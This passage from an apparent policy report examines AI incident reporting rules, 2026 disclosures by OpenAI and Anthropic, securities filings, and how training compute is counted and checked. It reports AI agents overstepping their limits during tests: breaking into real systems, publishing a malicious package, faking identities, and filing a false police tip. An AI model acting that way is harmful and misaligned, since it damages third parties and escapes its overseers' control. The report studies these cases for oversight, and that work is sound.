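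They call ASRS the "gold standard" of voluntary reporting but doubt that it would transfer easily to AI. The US railway regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some other FAA programmes rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

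ASRS mainly protects individuals from their regulator, whereas an AI developer reporting an incident also has to worry about customers and courts. A confidential channel for a developer's engineers would therefore be closer to the aviation model than one for the company. The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 direct companies' reports to the National Security Agency and a NIST centre, neither of which regulates AI developers. Their role resembles NASA's in ASRS, but voluntary guidance can't protect a company from lawsuits or from fines by other agencies.

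A badly drafted exemption can encourage concealment. Wei and Heim describe state laws that excused companies from reporting data breaches if the stolen data was encrypted. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

Environmental law more directly rewards companies for looking for violations. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that promptly reports and corrects a violation can avoid the whole punitive part of the penalty if it found the violation through a systematic audit, and 75% of that part if it found the violation another way. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule. Violations found through monitoring that the law already requires don't qualify. If an AI regulator copied this exclusion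 and also required a minimum level of monitoring, developers would get no penalty reduction for violations they found through that required monitoring.

### Which incidents should stay voluntary?

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining three channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, people and groups could report others voluntarily, and anyone, including journalists, could submit reports through an accessible public channel. The proposal draws partly on American healthcare, where voluntary reporting left incidents unreported and produced data that researchers could not compare. It also calls for an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

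Wei and Heim, of RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), agree with Dixon and Frase that developers hold only part of the relevant information and that voluntary channels can fill gaps left by mandatory ones. They differ mainly on how much to unify reporting. Dixon and Frase want a single national authority to set minimum requirements for all three channels, and other agencies could adapt those requirements. Wei and Heim leave open whether to use a common standard or several parallel systems, though their doubts about combining learning with punishment are a reason to prefer separate systems.

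That caution seems justified for voluntary reports, but Dixon and Frase better address the problem of developers that prefer not to know. They recommend exploring automated collection of technical incident data, which would leave developers less choice about what gets recorded.

Sources disagree more about how much reporting should be compulsory. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends extending EU reporting duties to all types of incidents, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. It also suggests that governments support independent databases to cross-check what companies report. Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold could overwhelm a reporting system with reports of doubtful value. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to require reports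 of events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, but keep reporting of near-misses and operational failures voluntary.

The narrower duty is better for monitoring. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from medicine that near-misses may be 300 times as common as events that cause harm. If the same were true of AI and each report cost a developer $1,000, a duty to report near-misses would add $300,000 in paperwork for every harmful event. That would discourage the monitoring most likely to catch a problem early. Listing near-misses in a short table at regular intervals would cost much less than reporting each one separately.

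Relying on developers to report serious incidents voluntarily would be riskier. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have joined an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found its implementation and use unclear. Unclear duties are also a problem. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. It recommends interpreting the duty more broadly and strengthening incentives for voluntary reports.

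### Does leniency weaken deterrence?

The main objection to leniency is that companies will take less care to prevent violations if reporting them reduces the penalty. Suppose a $250,000 safeguard would prevent a violation that otherwise costs the developer an average of $300,000 in penalties. The developer will buy the safeguard. If the regulator waives the whole penalty for anyone who reports, the developer can skip the safeguard, let the violation happen and report it without paying anything.

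Kaplow and Shavell propose reducing the penalty for reported violations rather than abolishing it. If the regulator charges $290,000 for a reported violation, the developer still saves money by buying the safeguard, and still prefers to report if something goes wrong. Full immunity is less dangerous in aviation because pilots have strong personal reasons to avoid a crash, whatever the FAA does. An AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm it causes, so copying the aviation waiver for serious incidents would be a mistake. The waiver makes more sense for near-misses, where the information is valuable and nobody has been harmed.

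The right discount is hard to choose because the regulator must estimate its chance of discovering a violation without knowing how many remain hidden. If it believes it finds 30% of violations but finds only 10%, concealment costs a developer $100,000 on average, and developers have little reason to pay $290,000 to confess. A regulator that wants reports should therefore set the reduced penalty lower than its best estimate implies and accept some loss of deterrence.

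Competition law provides some evidence that leniency can strengthen deterrence overall. American prosecutors treat companies leniently if they confess early to taking part in a cartel, a secret agreement to fix prices or divide markets. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) uses 20 years of cartel prosecutions to estimate that this policy raised the rate of cartel detection by 62% and lowered the rate of cartel formation by 59%. These figures depend on Miller's model, since nobody can count undetected cartels.

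The result may not carry over to AI. Each member of a cartel has reason to fear that another will confess first. A developer that hides an incident in its own test environment has no partner who might confess, but any employee who knows about the incident could create a similar risk of exposure if the law protected whistleblowers and gave them somewhere to report.

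## What did developers disclose in 2026, and could it be checked?

Between July and October 2026, a series of incidents came to light in which AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had used other people's computer systems without permission. The table lists the main incidents. A dash marks a detail that the accounts cited below do not establish.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it | Notice to those affected | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
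|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Break-ins at three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one could not be reached | 30 July | Anthropic |
| A fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| UK government tests (models from both) | 25–28 July | — | — | By 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |
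| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | 10 September | By 13 October | — |
| US visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | — | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic and the police, on the same day |

### The cases

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a break-in to its systems without naming OpenAI. Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that the two companies issued a joint statement five days later confirming OpenAI's role. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) report in *Deviant Machines* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a software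 repository they had turned into a message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI's statement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The company found six in which a model had broken into an organisation's systems, with three organisations affected in total. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests.

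- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it carried on after its written reasoning had identified the system as real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
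- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once its reasoning had identified the target as real.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

A fourth break-in became public in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others that the company considered as severe.

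The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the next case in its own work. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that agents built on Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. These included creating fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it had not told them not to use it, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use. The disagreement seems to be more about what limits the agents had been given than about what they did.

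In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to public and non-public files on a portal for Australian Medicare statistics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI identified the access in August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face breach, and told the Australian government on 10 September in an email to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the choice of mailbox.

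Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious behaviour. Claude models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a form on a real website, got around tokens or fees that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. In the best-known case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed, the model used the real State Department site. Hoefer puts the total at 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

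The false tip concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Police software marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that the model's instructions forbade creating accounts and submitting destructive content but did not explicitly forbid filling in forms.

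OpenAI had earlier disclosed that its agents also used American government sites, those of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. That Russian report is based on Bloomberg's coverage.

These cases can't show which company has the better safety record. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who coded 18 incidents from this period, warn that disclosure determines which incidents are recorded. Anthropic appears in the table more often than OpenAI, but that could be because it had more incidents, searched more thoroughly or published more of what it found.

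### How long did each step take?

Hoefer points out that the police tip involves at least three time intervals. Splitting each delay into three parts makes it easier to see where the time went. When a company gave only the month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible delays.

| Case | From event to detection | From detection to notice | From notice to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 7 days from the end of the attack | At most 1 day | Hugging Face had already spoken |
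| Anthropic's July cases | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days | 3 days |
| Anthropic's January case | 182–242 days | At most 39 days | — |
| Medicare portal | 32–91 days | 10–40 days | — |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |

The Australian government waited between 72 and 101 days in total. In most cases, the longest delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Philadelphia's police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to*. That delay lasted 81 days, 72 of which passed before Anthropic found the tip. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would have shortened only the other nine days.

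Better monitoring could shorten the first part. Anthropic acknowledges that watching the test logs as they came in would have helped it find the problem sooner. It also acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. OpenAI's review covered 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, and AI flagged material for people to examine. Searching that much data afterwards takes weeks, and by then the affected organisation may have lost the records it needs to investigate.

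The Medicare case also involved a delay of 10 to 40 days after OpenAI identified the access. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company should have been much quicker. He said its practice is to contact an organisation as soon as it is confident it has identified an incident, but he did not commit to a deadline. The company decides for itself when it is confident, so outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a slow one. Lehane said some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to hear at once. Arnold and Llerena propose two-stage reports, starting with a brief notice, which could satisfy both.

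Some of these dates are much easier to confirm than others. Philadelphia's police have the false tip, dated 18 July, and know when Anthropic contacted them, but they have only the company's word that it found the tip on 28 September. The Australian government can likewise confirm when the email arrived but not when OpenAI first noticed the access. A deadline that runs from discovery therefore depends on the date outsiders are least able to check.

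In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar again asked Anthropic whether anyone at the company or Irregular saw anomalous activity in the test environments before 23 July, including unexpected outbound network traffic. According to the letter, Anthropic's earlier reply did not address this question. The office also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. If those logs exist and nobody has altered them, an investigator could establish when the warning signs first appeared, but that would not prove when an employee first understood them.

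### Does the record look like unravelling?

At first sight, one developer's disclosure seems to prompt others. OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, Anthropic started searching two days later and published within ten days of OpenAI's statement, and the UK cases were public by 4 August. After one developer discloses an incident, people become more suspicious of the others' silence, and a company with a mild incident has more reason to admit it.

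Suppose outsiders rate the worst incident a silent company might be hiding on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 10 (catastrophic). Before July they might have guessed 1, so a company with an incident rated 3 would have looked worse for disclosing it. If the Hugging Face breach raised the guess to 5, the same company would look better for disclosing it. Anthropic invites this comparison in its July report by stressing that its models used an open connection rather than a newly discovered flaw, that the company found the incidents through its own review, and that its most recent model stopped.

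In the theory, however, the company with the best record discloses first and the one with the worst stays silent. In 2026, the most serious known case came out first, and its victim started the process of disclosure. The theory also doesn't explain why developers said nothing before July. If outsiders had already been treating silence as bad news, developers would have had a reason to search their records and report the results in the spring. Outsiders probably had little idea that such incidents were happening, so developers faced little of the suspicion that Amir and colleagues link to the disclosure of cyber-attacks.

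Several other explanations fit at least as well.

**Developers may not have known about their incidents.** Anthropic says it found its first three within two days of starting to look. If so, the Hugging Face breach prompted it to look for evidence rather than disclose evidence it already had. In Dye's model, this would be a rise in the share of companies that hold evidence. The question in the congressional letter matters because if someone had noticed strange traffic in May, the delay would look more like concealment or neglect.

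**Someone else could have revealed the incident.** Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI said anything, so OpenAI had to either admit its part or risk investigators tracing the attack to it. A developer that tells an affected organisation also can't control when the incident becomes public. Philadelphia's police issued their own statement two days after Anthropic contacted them. A company that expects this will want to publish its own account by the time the affected organisation does.

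Anthropic published its July report while the government was deciding how to regulate AI developers. Straight Arrow notes that a June executive order gave the White House until that same weekend to draw up a voluntary framework for advanced models. A developer might have hoped that candour would make the government more receptive to its views. By October, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may prefer bad news to come out before investors buy, although nothing in Anthropic's reports shows that this influenced their timing.

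The companies may value candour for its own sake. Anthropic presents its October report as part of an effort to publish more often about its models' behaviour, outside the documents it issues with new models. Its staff may believe that other developers need to know about these failures. That motive is hard to separate from a wish for a good reputation, since both would lead to the same report.

The strongest evidence for voluntary disclosure would be a developer reporting an incident that no outsider was likely to discover. Anthropic's January case comes closest, because it had gone unnoticed for more than six months. But staff found it while assembling transcripts for METR, whose reviewers might have spotted it. The expected review could explain both the discovery and the disclosure. A new reason to look for incidents and a greater risk of exposure seem to explain the summer's disclosures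 better than unravelling does.

We can't tell from the record how many incidents developers found but didn't disclose. An AI specialist interviewed by Reuters and cited by Mint suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. That is plausible, but it is only the specialist's opinion.

### Do AI incidents appear in securities filings?

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested whether publicly known AI incidents appear in the reports to investors that US-listed companies file with the SEC. They started with 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. They then searched each company's annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of important events from the 12 months after each incident.

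| Strongest disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

An investor could identify 7 of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%, from the filings. In 84 of the 278 cases with general language, that language covered both the type of technology and the type of harm. In the other 194, it matched only one of them. The study did not test whether companies added the language because of the incident, so some of it may have been there for years.

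The few incidents that appeared mostly had a large financial effect or a formal legal consequence. Reported financial effects included about $304 million at Zillow, a property company, and about $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. This fits the filings' purpose of telling investors what might change the value of their shares. A chatbot error can seriously harm someone without noticeably changing Alphabet's profits.

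Severity seems to have mattered less, although the numbers are too small to be sure. Companies substantively disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents (4.8%) and 4 of the 215 least severe ones (1.9%). Chincholikar and Chawla calculate that even if the true disclosure rate had been three times as high for severe incidents, their test would have had only a 23% chance of detecting the difference.

To check the main result, they read every relevant filing for 40 incidents that had appeared to lack substantive disclosure, and found that the keyword search had missed nothing. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of the 307 incidents, but leaving out the five companies with the most incidents still gave a non-disclosure rate of 92.5%. The weakest category is legal consequences, because the coders did not reliably agree about it. The number of substantive disclosures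 is between five and seven, depending on how those cases are classified.

The study does not show that companies broke the law or hid the other 300 incidents. The database relies on media reports, so every incident in the sample was already public, and failures that stayed inside a company may be missing. The study also counted only information in the filings, so it would have missed an explanation that a company gave only in a press release, a blog post or a call with investors.

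The study also excludes private companies, which accounted for 243 of the incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla could not use. OpenAI and Anthropic were private during the period studied. If Anthropic completes its share sale, it will have to file these reports too, but judging by the study, they are unlikely to disclose an incident like the false police tip.

A clearer rule might change that for some incidents. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents are material and add AI risks to existing filings, as it did for cyber-attacks in 2023. Its examples include systematic model failures, major outages, errors that require remediation for many customers, and the loss of an essential outside model. Such a definition might cover a failure that affects thousands of customers, but probably not 20 incomplete visa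 applications, which cost Anthropic little but showed that a model would leave a practice environment and use a real government service.

### How many published claims can outsiders check?

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Chaudhury used six criteria, designed for the purpose, to assess whether someone could validate each claim using only the information released with it. About 13 of the claims (21%) passed. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and a lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat the evaluation.

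Chaudhury presents this audit as a proof of concept, and the sample is small. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample of everything developers publish, the true share could plausibly be between about 13% and 33%. The test is also deliberately strict, so a true claim can fail it, and a regulator with access to confidential material might be able to confirm some claims that the public can't.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a larger sample and a different standard. It rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD principles. The claims came from 68 model cards (documents that describe a model and its limits) on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford University benchmarking project.

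| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

The interval around the 38.1% figure, 33.5% to 42.8%, accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for differences in how readers might rate the same claims. The result is also hard to apply to the largest developers because of the mix of sources. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, and university researchers write the HELM reports, not the companies whose models they test. A sample of claims by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alone might score better or worse.

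The two studies can report 21% and 38.1% without disagreeing, because a claim can have good support, such as a test result with a clearly described method, even if outsiders lack the data to repeat the test. Mahule's comparison within a single sample is more informative. Safety claims had less support than the sample as a whole, although they are the claims a regulator or worried customer would most want to rely on.

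Neither study concentrated on incident reports, but Chaudhury's three problems are easy to find in those from 2026. Anthropic wrote that its October cases had "minimal real-world impact" but did not say what it counted as minimal. In September it stated that a search of 481 million transcripts had found no other case of similar severity, a result that depends on how the company measured severity and how well the search worked.

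Limited access is the hardest problem to fix because some of the secrecy protects the victims. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and limited the detail about each case, both at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether to be named. Outsiders can compare two accounts of an incident only when the affected organisation chooses to speak, as Philadelphia's police did. For its July cases, Anthropic planned to give METR access to every transcript but promised the public only one, a lightly redacted record of the run that produced the PyPI package.

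## How is training compute counted, and can outsiders check the figure?

A training compute total is easier to check than most published claims about AI models because it is the product of a few numbers, and anyone who learns those numbers can repeat the calculation. The two standard methods, one based on the model and the other on the hardware, use different records, so each can be used to check the other.

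### The two calculations

The first method counts the operations that the model's design requires. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

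A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^25 FLOP.

The second method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation it sustains about 4 × 10^14. At that speed, 10,000 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 289 days.

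The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose models set out both formulas and let developers use either one, or a method of their own. Erben and colleagues, in a study for the Commission's research service, would require developers to use both. They see the hardware method as the better basis for regulation, partly because it reveals less. The model method requires the sizes of the model and its training data, which developers often treat as secret.

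For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, the first formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 given by a more detailed calculation that allows for very long training texts. At 40% utilisation, the 16,384 H100s Meta used would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues consider usual for leading models.

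A developer can misapply either formula. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the first formula. For a model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token, counting all of them would make the total ten times too high. In the second formula, the peak speed depends on numerical precision, since chips run roughly twice as fast with 8 bits per number as with 16. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that trained in 8-bit format but used the chip's 16-bit peak speed would report about half of the true total.

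### When the numbers don't match

Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, for a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Its hardware records show that 10,000 H100s worked on the model for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have performed 3.1 × 10^25 operations. The report and the records agree only if utilisation was about 12%, well below the usual range. There may be an innocent explanation, such as frequent breakdowns. But the reported training would have taken only 26 days at 40% utilisation, so the regulator can ask what the chips were doing for the other 64.

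One of the Commission's own examples contains a similar puzzle. The example is a language model with one billion parameters that trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. Assuming 50% utilisation, the guidelines put its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For the first formula to give the same total, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the highest token count given for any other model in the guidelines. Utilisation may have been far below 50%, or some of the chip-hours may have gone to other work, such as running a larger model to teach the small one. The guidelines calculate this model's total by only one method, so the discrepancy is easy to miss.

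Honest estimates also differ. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found an average difference of about 1.4 times. They cite earlier research that put the maximum at about 2 times. They would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. That seems too lenient for a regulator enforcing a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, because a developer that used 5 × 10^25 could report 9 × 10^24 and the gap would be less than six times. Any gap of more than two times deserves at least an explanation.

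Small understatements near the threshold are much harder to catch. The Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so a report of 9 × 10^24 is compatible with a true total of up to 1.17 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues suggest using the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. If the model method gives 9 × 10^24 and the hardware method gives 1.26 × 10^25, the mean is about 1.06 × 10^25 and the model is over the threshold. Using the mean would stop developers from choosing whichever method gives the lower total.

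Electricity use provides a third estimate. Suppose each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The 10,000 chips that reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days then use about 9.7 gigawatt-hours. If the developer reports 10^25 FLOP but 30 gigawatt-hours, it has either trained with about three times the compute it reported or used the power for something else. The AI Act's technical documentation already includes energy consumption, so a regulator could make this comparison without new powers.

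All three estimates may still rest on numbers that the developer supplied. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing them cannot reliably detect fraud, since a developer could falsify the chip-hours, tokens and energy consistently. Detailed logs are unwieldy because a hardware failure occurs about every 30 minutes in a run with 100,000 chips. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers submit averages instead of a log for each chip, although averages are also easier to invent. When two jobs share a chip, outsiders also can't tell from its utilisation data how much work each job did.

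### What belongs in the total?

A developer's total can be too low, even if the arithmetic is correct, because it leaves out part of the work. The AI Act counts computation used to enhance a model's capabilities before release, including the generation of synthetic data (training data that an AI model produces). The Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test that would count computation that directly updates the model's parameters or creates training material dependent on the model's current state, and exclude work that other models could reuse.

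| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores | Counts updates and other work that adds to capabilities | Count updates and the model's practice attempts |
| Synthetic data | Counts the generation of non-public data, including discarded samples | Leave it out if other models could use the data |
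| Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one | Leaves out the larger model's training | Count running the larger model during training, but not its own training |
| Reward models, which score another model's answers | Leaves out their training | Usually count only running them |
| Failed experiments | Leaves them out | Leave them out |
| A model assembled from existing models | Includes the training behind all the combined parameters | By default, count only the largest of the models |

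In reinforcement learning, the updates alone can be a poor measure of training compute. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the updates would miss more than 99% of this computation. Both sets of rules would include the self-play.

This matters more now than when lawmakers wrote the thresholds. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that pre-training, the initial phase of training, made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU was drafting the AI Act. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, and Epoch AI warns that regulations often don't account for these methods. The Commission's guidelines count some of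 this compute, but leave out reward models and the training of the larger model in distillation.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has its own standard. Its *Issue Brief* describes training compute as a useful proxy for capability until better measures mature. Erben and colleagues say that their measurement rules generally agree with the Forum's but that the two differ on other matters, such as fixed reporting timelines. The Forum's members have an interest in a narrow definition because the thresholds apply to them. The agreement with Erben and colleagues' study, which was written for a regulator, is some reassurance, although the narrower approach to synthetic data clearly helps developers.

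### How the definition can move a model over the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer selected one trillion of those tokens as the best quarter of the text generated by an older model, which has 500 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating all four trillion tokens took 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

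| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new model's training | 7.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Also the generated text that it kept | 8.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Also the generated text that it threw away | 1.12 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Also the older model's training | 6.12 × 10^25 | Yes |

Under the Commission's rule, the third total applies, so the model is over the threshold. Under the proposal by Erben and colleagues, the developer could leave out the compute used to generate the text because other models could also learn from that text, and the total would fall to 7.2 × 10^24. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the Act, which explicitly mentions synthetic data generation.

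The Commission's rule exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. If the developer in the example published its generated text, the total would therefore drop back to 7.2 × 10^24 without any change to the model. But the developer would also be giving the text to its rivals, which probably limits how often a developer would do this just to avoid regulation.

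The older model's training is by far the largest item in the table, and neither set of rules counts it. Erben and colleagues explain that nobody knows how to work out how much of one model's training improved another. Counting all of it would also push every small model that learned from a very large one over the threshold. But if it is left out, a distilled model may inherit abilities that took far more computation to create than its own total includes.

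Merging models creates another loophole. If a developer trains ten models with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each and combines them into a mixture-of-experts model, the Commission's approach gives a total of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, while counting only the largest model gives 3 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues prefer the lower figure because combining models doesn't add their capabilities together, but they recognise that developers could use this rule to hide computation. They see no evidence that this is common and would revisit the rule if it became so. A regulator might do better to start with the sum and let the developer argue for less, since the developer knows how it built the model.

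A third loophole involves changes that another company makes to a model after its release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than one-third of the original training compute. If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could add 9 × 10^24 without taking on those duties, although that amount alone is nearly enough to reach the systemic-risk threshold. The rule spares the many businesses that make small adjustments, but the allowance grows with the original model's training compute.

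Thresholds may also influence how developers design models. Erben and colleagues calculate that networks that replace most multiplications with simple operations on single bits could reduce the multiplier in the first formula from 6 to about 0.16, which would cut a total of 10^25 to less than 3 × 10^23. Their calculation is based on how much energy the simpler operations save rather than on the number of operations. A regulator would have good grounds to reject such a discount, because the Commission's rule counts every operation equally.

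### Estimating the total from outside

Developers rarely publish their training compute. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China's DeepSeek was the only company building specialised reasoning models that had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its computation. Meta published an unusually full account of Llama 3.1. Outsiders who don't know the parameter and token counts of a closed model, such as the leading models of 2026, can't use the first formula and usually have to start with the hardware.

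GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, shows how uncertain the result can be. OpenAI reportedly trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. An outsider who knows only this and assumes the usual ranges for duration (two to four months) and utilisation (20% to 60%) would estimate a total between about 8 × 10^24 and 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The middle of that range is about 2 × 10^25, but its lower end is below the European threshold. Learning how long the training took, for example from an accurate leak or remark by an executive, would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of six to a factor of three.

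Outsiders can also estimate compute from a model's test results by using scaling laws in reverse. Erben and colleagues suggest using this method to identify models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute. It needs no secret information, but it can wrongly flag developers that reported accurately. Erben and colleagues cite a study in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a mathematics test after specialised training that added only about 2% to its compute. Because a more efficient training method looks much like an understated total, an unusual score can justify questions but not a penalty.

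### What cloud companies know

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which hold records that the developer can't easily alter. These companies charge by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that chip-hours convert into a total number of operations. They propose that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who use very large amounts of computation, as banks must identify theirs.

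*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that cloud providers could work out the type of a job and the amount of compute it used, mostly from non-confidential information they already have. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network for two months is probably training a large model, while one that rents the same number in scattered small groups is more likely to be answering users' requests. Without more detailed measurements, billing records give only a ceiling on the size of a run, because the customer may have left some chips idle or used them for other work. A regulator enforcing a compute threshold can still use that ceiling.

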